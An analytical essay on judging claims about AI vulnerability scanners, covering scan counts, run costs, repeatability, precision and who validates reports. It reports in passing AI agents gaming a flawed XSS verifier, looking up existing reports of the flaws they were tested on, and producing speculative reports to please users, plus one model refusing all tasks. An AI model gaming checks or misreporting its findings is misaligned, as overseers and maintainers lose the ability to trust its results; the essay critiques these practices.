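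The two critical PHP flaws that became known in October 2026 as PHP2Shell also raise the question of what other software was scanned. Researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP issued emergency fixes. The headlines and summaries of Constantin (2026), *PHP2Shell*, and Sabin (2026), *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, present a major AI discovery but mention no other software that the researchers audited. Calif published a write-up of the flaws on the same day. The firm's article index, *$ cat bugs.txt*, has recent entries on flaws in PHP, OpenBSD and Apple's iOS, but it doesn't list audits, so one that found nothing might not appear there.

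Audits of other programs hardly matter to PHP's users, but they matter when someone cites PHP2Shell as evidence of what AI will find in the next widely used program. Finding two critical flaws after auditing PHP alone would suggest that similar flaws are common, whereas finding two after auditing fifty comparable programs would suggest that they are rare or that the models usually miss them.

OpenAI's open-source programme comes closer to giving a usable total of the projects searched. *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes OpenAI's joint effort with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which engineers review what the models find. After the first week, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* says that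 the engineers worked with 19 projects that week, so 19 appears to be the number they searched, rather than only the number where they found bugs. It names nine of them, including curl and Python but not PHP. Readers also need the count for each project, because the overall figures don't show whether every project had a few bugs or two projects had nearly all of them.

Some reports say how much software was scanned but not what was found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos on 50 of its own code repositories. CyberScoop reports that number and the company's favourable impressions, but not how many flaws the model found or how many repositories had none.

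A reader who can put questions to the publisher should ask:

- How many projects did you scan, and in how many did you confirm nothing?
- Who chose them, and did they choose before seeing any results?
- Which version of each project did you scan, and which tools had searched it before?
- Had your team already found flaws in any of them?
- Which languages are they written in, and which kinds of flaw could your system confirm?
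- Did the system start with the whole project, or did someone give it a file or a function?
- Did you stop any scan early because it was finding little?

Often readers have only the announcement. If every project it names has at least one find, that suggests projects without finds were left out, particularly when the list is long and includes heavily audited software. A series of articles with one find in each suggests the same. Readers can also compare a company's announcements over time. If it said in spring that it was scanning a project and the autumn results don't mention that project, the scan may have found nothing, or the maintainers may still be fixing what it found.

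None of these signs proves that a publisher left anything out, since a good system can find something in every project when it scans software whose vulnerabilities are easy to find. The maintainers may be able to settle the question because they know which reports they received. But they won't always know about a scan that produced no report, so readers depend on the publisher to disclose those scans.

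## Count every run and its cost, including the runs that failed

Even when an AI system finds a flaw, most of its runs in that project may find nothing, and those runs also cost money. A publisher who quotes only the cost of the successful run can leave out nearly all of the project's cost.

Anthropic reported the cost of the run that found the OpenBSD flaw Semgrep later used in its test, as well as the total cost of all the runs. The flaw is a 27-year-old mistake in how the operating system tracks which network packets have arrived, and it lets a remote attacker crash the machine. Carlini and colleagues write that the run in which Mythos Preview found it cost under $50, and that it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000. They add that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

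The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, the average cost was around $500 each. But Carlini and colleagues call the crash the most critical flaw they found in OpenBSD, so someone who wanted a flaw that serious would have paid up to $20,000 for it. The cost per finding for the same search can therefore be given as $50, $500 or $20,000, depending on which runs and findings one counts.

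Their figures for FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, are less exact. Several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities, as well as a 16-year-old flaw that the researchers thought would be hard to exploit. If "several hundred" means 300 to 900, the average run cost about $11 to $33.

Counting failed runs changes the cost per vulnerability much less when most runs succeed. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities from a competition for AI security tools, at a total cost of $1,785.60. That is $44.64 per attempted challenge and $49.60 per solved one, or 11% more. The whole OpenBSD search, by contrast, cost about 400 times as much as its successful run.

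A reader also cannot calculate the total by multiplying the cost of a successful run by the number of runs, because failed runs can cost more. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. In one configuration, the most expensive success cost $14.30 and the most expensive failure cost $31.30, and some failed runs lasted nearly five hours. A one-hour limit per case would have lost only two of that configuration's successes. Publishers should state any such limit, because it affects both cost and success rate.

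### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Suppose that each run has the same chance, p, of finding a particular flaw, and that the runs are independent. The chance that one run misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the OpenBSD flaw, one success in 1,000 runs gives an estimated success rate of 0.1% per run. At that rate, another 1,000 runs would have a 63% chance of finding the flaw again. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs, which would cost up to $60,000 at $20 each.

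A single success is weak evidence about a rate, though. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. The cost of a likely repeat varies enormously across that range:

| Chance of success per run | Runs for a 95% chance of a repeat | Cost at $20 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56% | about 530 | about $11,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about $60,000 |
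| 0.003% | about 100,000 | about $2 million |

Even this is only a rough guide, because Anthropic did not run the same search a thousand times. The model first ranked the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. The researchers then asked each agent to focus on a different file, starting with the most promising. Most of the thousand runs therefore had almost no chance of finding this flaw, because they focused on code that did not contain it.

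If only one run started on the vulnerable file, the result is one success in one attempt, which is compatible with any success rate above 2.5%. If the model would find the flaw 95% of the time when given that file, one more pass through all the files, for under $20,000, would have a 95% chance of finding it again. If it would find the flaw only 10% of the time, reaching the same chance would take 29 passes and up to $580,000. Anthropic could narrow this range a good deal by publishing how many runs started on that file.

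Two security companies tried to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw with models that anyone could use, and got different results. Vidoc Security reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw and GPT-5.4 did not, and that scanning a single file always cost less than $30. Opus 4.6 never succeeded in Semgrep's eight runs on the whole file. The results may differ because the companies used different prompts and tools, or by chance, since there were so few runs.

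### Heelan's 200 runs on Linux

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, May 2025) is an early example of how to report repeated runs. It describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Current models are far stronger, so the success rates are now of historical interest, but few later announcements report failures as openly.

Heelan had already found one flaw in ksmbd by hand. It was a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using a piece of memory after releasing it. He gave o3 the roughly 3,300 lines of code needed to understand the flaw, told it to look for use-after-free bugs, and ran the same query 100 times. The model found the flaw in eight runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. Heelan counted the remaining 28 reports as false positives. (These add up to 102, so some runs may have produced more than one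 report, or one of the counts may be slightly off.)

Because he published the failures, readers can calculate figures he did not give. Eight of o3's 36 reports were real, a precision of 22%. At an 8% success rate, someone would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding the flaw, and those runs would also produce about ten false reports to check.

Readers can also test Heelan's comparison of o3 with older models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none, and o3 in eight. Heelan described o3 as a two- to threefold improvement on Sonnet 3.7. That may be right, but two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in five.

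He then made the task harder by giving o3 about 12,000 lines of code, again for 100 runs. The model found the original flaw in only one run. While reading the other reports, Heelan noticed one about a similar flaw he had not known about, in the code that logs users off. That was the zero-day in his title. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

The run count doesn't include the work that made the search possible. Heelan had been auditing ksmbd himself, so he knew which code and which type of flaw were worth trying, and the new flaw involved the same piece of data as the old one. He had not run enough tests to know whether the instructions in his prompt helped, and he compared writing them to "saying a prayer". The post does not give a price, but the input sizes it reports come to about 2.7 million tokens for the first hundred runs and 10 million for the second.

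### Reporting the best of many runs

A publisher can also run a system several times on each task and report only the best result. If each run has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight runs succeeds 57% of the time. Reporting the best result is a reasonable way to estimate what a persistent attacker could do, as long as the publisher states the number of runs. Comparing that result with another system's single run is unfair.

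A best-of-eight score can also hide how a system fails. A score of 50% could come from a system that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, or from one with an 8.3% chance of solving each task on each run. Eight more runs would not change the first system's score but would raise the second's to about 75%.

Ranking models by their best round instead of their average can change the order. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on known flaws in four WordPress plugins, using five prompts per plugin, in three rounds. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, found the flaw in 50%, 35% and 60% of tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 50%, 50% and 45%. MiniMax leads by ten points if each model is judged by its best round, but both average 48%. Each round had only 20 tests per model, so the 25-point difference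 between MiniMax's second and third rounds comes from five tests.

For ExploitBench, Anthropic published a chart with the best grade in three trials, the average number of capabilities across all trials, and the spending on model use. Readers can compare the best grade with the average to see whether a high grade reflects reliable skill or one lucky trial.

Some runs are blocked, so they neither succeed nor fail. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), which tests AI systems on flaws in the rules that applications are meant to enforce, describes an experiment with 160 scheduled runs, of which 8 succeeded, 131 failed and 21 were blocked. GPT-6 Astra accounted for 20 of the blocked runs because it refused every task on policy grounds. The overall success rate is 5.0% with the blocked runs included and 5.8% without them. The choice matters more for Astra, because including them would give it a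 score of zero and suggest that it lacked the ability, when it had attempted none of the tasks. The researchers left Astra unranked and listed the blocked runs separately.

### A smart-contract search that earned $218

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, published nearly all the figures a reader needs to judge whether a search paid for itself. They studied smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. A flaw in one can be priced directly by how much money an attacker could take. They ran all the attacks in simulation.

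They began with about 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept only tokens that people had recently traded, that had verified source code, and that had at least $1,000 available for trading. This left 2,849 contracts with no known vulnerabilities. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each, with these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Contracts scanned | 2,849 |
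| Vulnerable contracts found | 2 |
| Total cost of model use | $3,476 |
| Cost per run | $1.22 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Total simulated proceeds | $3,694 |
| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

A run cost $1.22, but finding a flaw cost about 1,400 times as much because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. At least one of the two flaws the agent found was exploitable in practice, since an attacker used it to take about $1,000 four days after its discovery.

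The researchers concluded that profitable autonomous attacks are technically feasible. That is fair as a claim about feasibility, at least if model use is the only cost, but the total profit was only $218. One exploit brought in about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so the search would have lost money if GPT-5 had missed either one. Two finds in 2,849 runs are compatible with success rates from about 0.009% to 0.25%, so the cost per find could be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000. The result doesn't show that a second, similar search would make a profit.

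Xiao and colleagues called their costs a rough upper bound because they expected costs to fall. Attackers could choose contracts more carefully, and newer models need fewer tokens.

In the same study's headline results, ten models together exploited 207 of 405 contracts, or 51%. Attackers had already exploited all 405, and each model had eight attempts at each one, for up to 80 attempts per contract. In the search of new contracts, GPT-5 had one attempt at each and succeeded on 0.07% of them. Using the 51% to predict the yield of a real search like this one would overestimate it by a factor of about 700.

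### Whether a second scan finds the same flaws

Scanning the same code twice may produce two different lists of vulnerabilities. *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes how Contrast Security ran a simple scanner, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times on the same 50,000 lines of Java. Contrast sells a competing product that monitors applications while they run, and the post ends by recommending that approach.

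Only six of roughly 35 unique findings (17%) appeared in all three runs of the scanner, although the runs returned similar totals of 45, 47 and 47 findings. With a more expensive Opus model, seven of roughly 28 unique findings (25%) appeared in all three.

The 17% counts only findings that appeared in all three runs, so it makes the scanner seem less consistent than it is. A scanner that reported each of its findings 54% of the time would have about the same overlap. Even at that rate, a finding has nearly even odds of being missing from the next scan, and a user could easily mistake its absence for a successful fix. The percentage also depends on how Contrast merged duplicates. Each run returned more findings than the 35 unique ones from all three runs combined, and the post does not explain the merging rule.

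In another test, Contrast compared three scanners on the same code and reports that all three agreed on three of 59 findings, or 5%. One scanner returned only eight findings, so full agreement could hardly have exceeded 14%. The post's totals are also hard to reconcile, because the scanners returned 63 findings in total but the overlaps Contrast describes would require 79. Agreement was also a poor guide to whether a finding was real, since the simple scanner missed both of the flaws that Contrast considered the clearest true positives.

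A later headline, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026), gives the 5% without its denominator and applies it to AI security tools in general, though the figure comes from three scanners and one application.

IBM researchers ran a larger repeatability test, described in *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026). They scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with identical settings. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 candidates. The ten scans together reported 243 different candidates, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one.

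The formula for repeated runs overestimates coverage when some candidates are more likely to be reported than others, as happened here. An average scan reported 55% of the 243 candidates. If every candidate had the same 55% chance of appearing in each scan, three scans would have covered 91% of the total and five scans 98%. Three scans actually covered 76% and five covered 86%, because some candidates appeared in almost every scan and others hardly ever did.

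The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. The ten scans together reported four of them, and a typical scan reported one. Another 16 never reached the model because earlier stages of the system had filtered them out or never listed them, so repeating the scan any number of times would not have found them. A publisher could truthfully say that the system found four of the 21, but a user who paid about $161 for one scan should expect it to find one.

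A model may report real flaws more consistently across runs than false alarms. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. Their reference list consisted of findings from a scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. Of Claude's 158 matches with that list, 134 (85%) recurred in all five runs, compared with 22 (14%) of the 161 reports that were not on the list.

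The scoring rules probably exaggerate this contrast. A report matched a listed vulnerability if it named the right type, but two reports of unlisted vulnerabilities counted as the same only if they named the same type, file and line. Repetition also doesn't prove that a report is correct. In one project, all 25 Claude runs reported a database attack through a function that only printed its input. In another, all 25 reported a similar flaw that Snyk's own scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real.

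A system can also be consistent by failing in the same way each time. Neef and colleagues tested six models over three rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with the same result in all three rounds for 95% of the plugin and prompt combinations, but the number of flaws it never found was also the highest. The two Qwen models were consistent in only 50% of cases. Publishers should report repeatability together with the success rate.

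### Costs that publishers usually leave out

Most published costs cover only model use and leave out the work of building the system, trying out prompts and checking the results. Model use alone can be expensive, and *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports up to $1,247.66 for a single project.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and test environment, may take longer to build than the scan takes to run. Wu and colleagues' figure of $161 per scan excludes the work of turning a survey of 19,325 CVEs into 1,033 detection rules. A team that reuses its scaffold can spread that work over many projects, as Anthropic did when it searched OpenBSD and FFmpeg with a simple scaffold from its earlier work. Someone who wants to repeat one search has to build or adapt a scaffold first.

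Omitting discarded prompts can distort the reported success rate as well as the cost. If a team tries 20 prompts on a known flaw and publishes 100 runs with the best one, readers can't see the other 19 or tell how much luck influenced the choice. Neef and colleagues say they settled on their five prompts after several initial tests. Some of the rewording was justified, because a few agents had gone online and found existing reports of the flaws they were meant to find. Researchers can legitimately discard such runs, but they should report how many they discarded and why.

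Expert review can cost far more than running the models. Contrast's simple scanner went through 1.8 million lines of code in seven hours for $315 and returned 3,560 findings. The firm estimated that a security engineer would need half an hour to review each one. At $72 an hour, that comes to about $128,000. Contrast did not spend this money, and it concedes that many of the findings would not be worth an engineer's time. But reviewing only the 1,000 that the scanner rated as high severity would still cost $36,000, more than 100 times as much as the scan.

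Anthropic's cost figures also leave out human work. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a known Linux flaw in half a day for under $1,000. They then spent several days verifying and writing up that exploit and one other. Anthropic also paid outside contractors to check vulnerability reports before sending them to maintainers, but the $20,000 for OpenBSD covers only the runs.

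Small profits disappear once labour costs are included. The smart-contract search made $218 after model costs, which would pay for about three hours of an engineer's time at Contrast's rate.

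## Count the reports that were rejected, and ask who rejected them

The amount of work a scan creates depends largely on how many of its candidates are wrong. Publishers who give an error rate usually call it a "false positive rate" or a "true positive rate", but they use these names for several calculations. The rate also depends on who decided which candidates were wrong.

### Four rates from one scan

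Suppose researchers build a test program with 1,000 functions and make exactly 20 of them vulnerable. A scanner flags 50 functions, and 16 of those are vulnerable.

| | Vulnerable | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The table gives four different rates:

- Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable: 16 of 50, or 32%.
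- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged functions that are sound: 34 of 50, or 68%. It is always 100% minus the precision.
- The false positive rate, as statisticians define it, is the share of sound functions that the scanner flags: 34 of 980, or 3.5%.
- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the scanner flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Statisticians also call this the true positive rate.

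A seller could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 3.5% even if two in three reports were wrong. The figures differ so much because nearly all the functions are sound.

Security companies often say "false positive rate" when they mean the false discovery rate. Anthropic's "true positive rate" can cause a worse misunderstanding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it as the share of findings reviewed by outside firms that those firms confirmed as real. This is precision, which would be 32% in the invented scan, but statisticians use the term to mean recall, which would be 80%. A reader who sees the 94.2% on the dashboard but not the definition could conclude that Claude finds 94% of all vulnerabilities.

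A publisher can calculate precision for real software because precision uses only the top row of the table, and reviewers can check every report. Recall also uses the second row, so Microsoft could measure MDASH's recall only on flaws that its staff had planted or already knew about. Even an expert who audited all 950 unflagged functions could miss some flaws.

### Who decides what is real

A publisher's precision can rise or fall with no change in the scanner, because different judges answer different questions.

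| Judge | What a "yes" establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system itself | The claim survived another look by a model | Whether the flaw exists |
| A crash oracle or other automatic test | A particular input causes a particular error | Whether the error matters for security |
| An outside security firm | Experts reproduced the flaw and rated its severity | Whether the maintainer already knew of it or will fix it |
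| The maintainer | The project accepts the flaw as a vulnerability | Whether another project would have done the same |

A model's approval of its own work is weak evidence. In the Mythos Preview scan of curl, the AI system had marked the five candidates "confirmed", but the maintainers accepted only one as a vulnerability. A specification from the networking company Cisco, quoted in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, describes frontier models' claims as "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Cisco got better results by telling models to make each claim checkable and then verify it than by telling them to be careful.

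Models can be much better at judging reports when they have a specific claim and the code to check it against. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, the researchers had OpenAI's coding agent Codex judge 6,442 warnings from various scanners. They rechecked 621 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 94% of those.

An outside firm has human experts, but they don't know everything the maintainer knows. Anthropic (2026) uses six firms to reproduce the flaws its models find, rate their severity and write the reports. The firms can establish that a bug is real, but the maintainer may already have a report of it, or may consider it harmless because nobody uses the software in the way the attack requires.

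Maintainers can settle those questions, but they don't all draw the line between a bug and a vulnerability in the same place, and a project may move it. That line affected most of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl in November 2026. The maintainers accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs at all. The last was completely wrong, and Stenberg writes that its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned of.

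The scanner's precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if all real problems count. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Because curl had recently become stricter, the same 45 reports would probably have scored higher a year earlier.

### The 112 Firefox reports

The Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 found in early 2026 also give two very different rates. Anthropic's researchers validated the first vulnerability by hand before reporting it. By the time they submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. According to Anthropic, a Mozilla researcher then encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without validating each crash, even when they weren't sure it affected security. The team scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent 112 unique reports.

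According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla issued 22 CVEs for these reports, 14 of them rated high severity, and the other 90 or so were not security bugs. Anthropic's total of 112 reports includes the vulnerabilities, so if each CVE corresponds to one report, about 20% of the reports described a vulnerability.

The share of reports that described a real bug of any kind was much higher and may have been 100%. TechRadar's *Anthropic says it found a heap of Firefox security flaws* reports that Firefox 148 addressed most of the 112 reports and that later releases would fix the rest. This implies that Mozilla rejected none of them, although TechRadar does not say so.

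Even if all 112 reports were correct, that would not show that the error rate is zero. If a share e of all such reports were wrong, and errors were independent, the chance of seeing none in 112 would be (1 − e)¹¹². That chance falls to 5% when e is about 2.6%, so at 95% confidence the true error rate could be as high as 2.6%. At that rate, a browser maker with 112 reports to read would expect about three wrong ones, and a company that sent 10,000 reports would send about 260 wrong ones.

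This calculation also treats the 112 as typical of what the system would report elsewhere, but they may not be. An input that crashes a program is already evidence of a bug, so most false alarms would have been ruled out before anyone wrote a report. Anthropic also acknowledges in its technical account that Mozilla helped the team learn which kinds of finding were worth reporting. The near-perfect record therefore reflects the combination of the model, the crash test and Mozilla's advice. It can't be used to predict how often the model would be wrong about a missing permission check, which a crash wouldn't confirm.

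### Strict checks and the flaws they miss

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, extended the idea of a crash oracle to websites and other online applications. In a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, XBOW's Dolan-Gavitt said that just asking a model whether a vulnerability was real gave a very high rate of false alarms. XBOW instead had the model supply evidence and used ordinary software to check it.

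For the simplest check, XBOW planted a canary, a string too random to guess, somewhere an attacker should not be able to reach, such as a private file or an administrator's page. If the AI agent produced the string, it had got in. For a suspected database flaw, the agent had to supply two web requests, one that would make the database wait one second and another that would make it wait five. XBOW's software then sent both and timed the answers.

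Agents sometimes found ways around badly designed checks. To prove cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser, an agent had to supply a web address that made a message box appear. XBOW had forgotten to check the type of address, and one agent supplied an address that contained only the code for the message box and didn't involve the website. A flaw in the checking software can let a false report pass, so readers of a "machine-verified" claim should ask what the software checked.

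Making a check stricter reduces false alarms but can also exclude real flaws. Dolan-Gavitt's example was a flaw that lets an attacker read files on a server. XBOW could ask the agent for a single web request that returns the server's password file, but that check would let through more false alarms. It could instead ask for a program that fetches any file by name, but that check would miss more real flaws, presumably including those that expose only one sensitive file.

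Some flaws have no good automatic test. Dolan-Gavitt listed mistakes in an application's own rules, such as letting one customer see another's records, as inherently hard to check. Canaries can also flag behavior that the software's makers intended. Many applications for home storage devices deliberately let their users read every file on the machine, so an agent can fetch the canary without having found a vulnerability. He called this a kind of false positive that remained even with canaries, so "zero false positives" in his title is an overstatement.

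XBOW used these checks to attack thousands of applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. It attacked each one 100 times for each type of flaw it sought. Failed attacks did not produce false reports, because the agent had no valid evidence to submit, so precision could be high even with an enormous number of failures. By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had a backlog of about 650 more issues. Of the 174, 46% were one kind of cross-site scripting, which its software could check without help from the target's owner. That flaw is common, but its share may have increased because it is easy to check.

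Some vendors argue that scanners should not aim for zero false alarms. Leano (2026), in *Xint’s False Positive Rate*, writes that a scanner which reports only reproducible bugs will miss problems that ought to be fixed, such as code that is safe in one configuration and unsafe in another. Xint has a commercial interest in this argument because its own scanner has a false positive rate of up to 25%, but Microsoft's results support it. On the CyberGym benchmark, MDASH found 44 real flaws that it then dismissed or could not demonstrate, and a strict check would have counted all of them as false alarms.

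How many false alarms are acceptable depends on who reads the reports. A company with a large security team may accept several false alarms for each extra flaw it finds in its own code. Volunteers who maintain a project may prefer ten valid reports to fifteen mixed with a hundred bad ones. A publisher can help both by stating what evidence it required and how many candidates lacked it.

### Error rates on the same code

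Most published error rates come from a company's scan of software it chose. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* offers a better comparison because it tested several tools on the same code. It used 265 known flaws to measure recall and 24 live open-source projects, or parts of projects, to measure false discoveries. In each live project, the tools looked for one type of flaw, such as memory that a program never releases.

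The two best performers were general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both, but the comparison still shows how much counting rejected reports can change a ranking.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws found, out of 265 | 165 (62%) | 192 (72%) |
| Reports on the 24 live projects | 44 | 131 |
| Live reports judged real | 35 (80%) | 28 (21%) |
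| Average cost per live project | $5.38 | $9.67 |
| Cost per report | $2.93 | $1.77 |
| Cost per real report | about $3.70 | about $8.30 |

Claude Code found slightly fewer real flaws than Codex on the live projects, and each one cost more than twice as much. Someone also had to dismiss 103 false alarms from Claude Code, compared with nine from Codex. A publisher could still present Claude Code as the better scanner by reporting only that it had higher recall on known flaws, raised three times as many reports on live projects and cost less per report. The researchers found that Codex made about 32 tool calls per report, such as searching the code or opening a file, while Claude Code made about 21, so Codex may have raised fewer false alarms because it checked more before reporting.

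Codex was one of the tools being compared and also judged the reports, so these figures may be biased in its favour. The researchers' manual check reduces that concern. They rechecked up to five accepted and five rejected reports for each tool on each project, which would cover all 44 of Codex's reports because it made so few. But they published only one accuracy figure for the whole sample, so readers can't tell whether Codex judged its own reports more leniently.

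The same study shows why a pooled rate can mislead. Codex classified 5,896 of the 6,442 warnings (92%) as false, but conventional tools without a language model produced about a third of those false alarms, so 92% is not the error rate of AI scanners. Another third came from a single research tool, IRIS, running on GPT-4. IRIS's false discovery rate fell from 98% with GPT-4 to 79% with GPT-5.4.

False alarms can also share a cause. CodeQL, a widely used conventional scanner, raised 6,345 warnings on one video-processing project. The researchers traced 4,827 of them to one coding habit. The developers didn't check whether certain functions had returned a valid result, because those functions always did. A maintainer who understood the habit could dismiss all 4,827 warnings at once, whereas reviewing that many unrelated false alarms could take months.

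In the test on the 265 known flaws, the researchers counted a warning as false if it concerned a known vulnerable file but did not match the known flaw. They conceded that a few of these warnings could have described real flaws that nobody had found yet. This rule somewhat understates every tool's precision, and would do so most for the tools that find the most new flaws.

When the researchers told the agents which functions a project used to reserve and release memory, recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Axios in May 2026 that about 30% of findings across its products were false positives, but that the rate fell as it taught the models about the software they were searching. It was using Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

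Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with these models, compared with five to ten in a normal month. If those 75 remained after its engineers removed the 30% that were false, the engineers reviewed about 107 candidates and dismissed 32, a manageable number for a large company. But Axios gives neither the number reviewed nor the rate after the improvement. The company's own engineers presumably judged the candidates, and they know their products far better than an outsider would.

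Other early users have described false alarms without giving numbers. CyberScoop reports that Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, said AI scanners made it harder to triage bugs and prove they can be exploited. The article adds that the tools tend to give users what they ask for even when it isn't there, in reports full of speculation that a person then has to follow up. Without a count, readers can't compare Cloudflare's experience with Palo Alto Networks' 30%.

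### What reaches a maintainer

The curl project judges security reports from many people using many tools. Stenberg estimated that about one report in six described a real vulnerability before AI-written reports became common. By the time of his talk at the FOSDEM 2026 conference, the rate had fallen to one in 20 or 30, according to LWN. Some reports described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened.

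By April the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put it at 15% to 16%, at or slightly above the 2024 level, although nearly every reporter now used AI. Many of the other reports described real bugs. For 2026 up to November, he put the share of "just a bug" reports at about 43%.

Better models are one likely reason for the recovery, but curl had also changed the incentives. Stenberg suspected that people sent worthless reports in the hope of a reward of up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. Curl stopped paying rewards on February 1, and the junk had largely gone when curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March. Some reporters also presumably discard bad candidates before sending anything. Curl's rate therefore covers only the reports it received and can't be used as the precision of any particular AI system.

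Curl's workload stayed higher even after the share of reports that were vulnerabilities returned to its old level. In April reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the volume had already more than doubled. Suppose the project used to receive 100 reports a year, of which 15 were vulnerabilities. At four times the volume and the same rate, it would receive 60 reports that were vulnerabilities and 340 that were not. Precision would be unchanged, but the maintainers would have to reject 255 more vulnerability claims a year.

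Each of those reports may also take longer to reject than one about a function that doesn't exist. By October, Stenberg was describing reports that were polished, technically correct and "often wrong about security" (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). He said that assessing an issue took hours to days and that better reports took longer. The hour per rejected report assumed earlier for the invented Company B is therefore probably too low.

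### Two ways to raise a published rate

A publisher can raise its precision by discarding weak candidates before it starts counting, without improving its AI system. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot with MDASH in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so at most 5% of the raw findings became separate reports.

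This filtering helps maintainers, who would much rather receive 99 reports than thousands. But it means two very different rates could both be accurate. If the maintainers confirmed 90 of the 99, the precision of the reports would be 91%, yet fewer than one in twenty raw findings would have led to a confirmed report. The rest would include duplicates and real bugs too minor to report, not just false alarms.

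A maintainer deciding whether to accept such reports needs the higher rate. A company that plans to run the system itself needs the lower rate and the hours GitHub and Microsoft spent on checking, because it will have to do that work. Schneier and Lie made a similar point about Mythos Preview, writing that without the false alarm rate of its unfiltered output, outsiders could not tell whether the published examples were representative.

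Xint discards candidates by severity. In a scan of the encryption library OpenSSL, it flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities and rated 17 of them critical. Its researchers tried to demonstrate those 17 and succeeded with 14. The three failures give the 18% "false positive rate" that Leano reports. They did not test the other 394 for this calculation. Across this scan and two similar ones, 13 of 65 tested candidates (20%) failed, which is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 31%. Leano explains the method and acknowledges that less severe findings may have a different rate. A buyer who saw only the company's figure of "<25%" could easily assume it applied to all 411.

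Candidates can also drop out of the count because nobody has judged them yet. GitHub reported more than 800 candidates under review and more than 20 disclosed flaws from one of its own AI projects. Dividing 20 by 800 would not give the project's precision, because many of the remaining candidates may turn out to be real.

A public tally can include rejected reports without showing how many were rejected. On its page for the Patch the Planet project, Trail of Bits counts 2,036 potential bugs and notes that the total includes reports closed during triage. It divides them into 1,357 "reported + confirmed", 213 with a fix awaiting approval and 466 with a merged fix. Those numbers add up to 2,036, so the closed reports must be counted in at least one of the three categories. A reader who took the labels literally would conclude that Trail of Bits had never rejected a report.

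The other way to raise a published rate is to count more outcomes as successes. Anthropic's "true positive rate" includes real bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. Suppose a firm reviews 100 findings, of which 60 are new and worth fixing, 15 are already known, 15 are real but not worth fixing, and 10 are false. Anthropic's method gives a rate of 90%, but only 60% of the findings are useful to a maintainer who wants new problems to fix.

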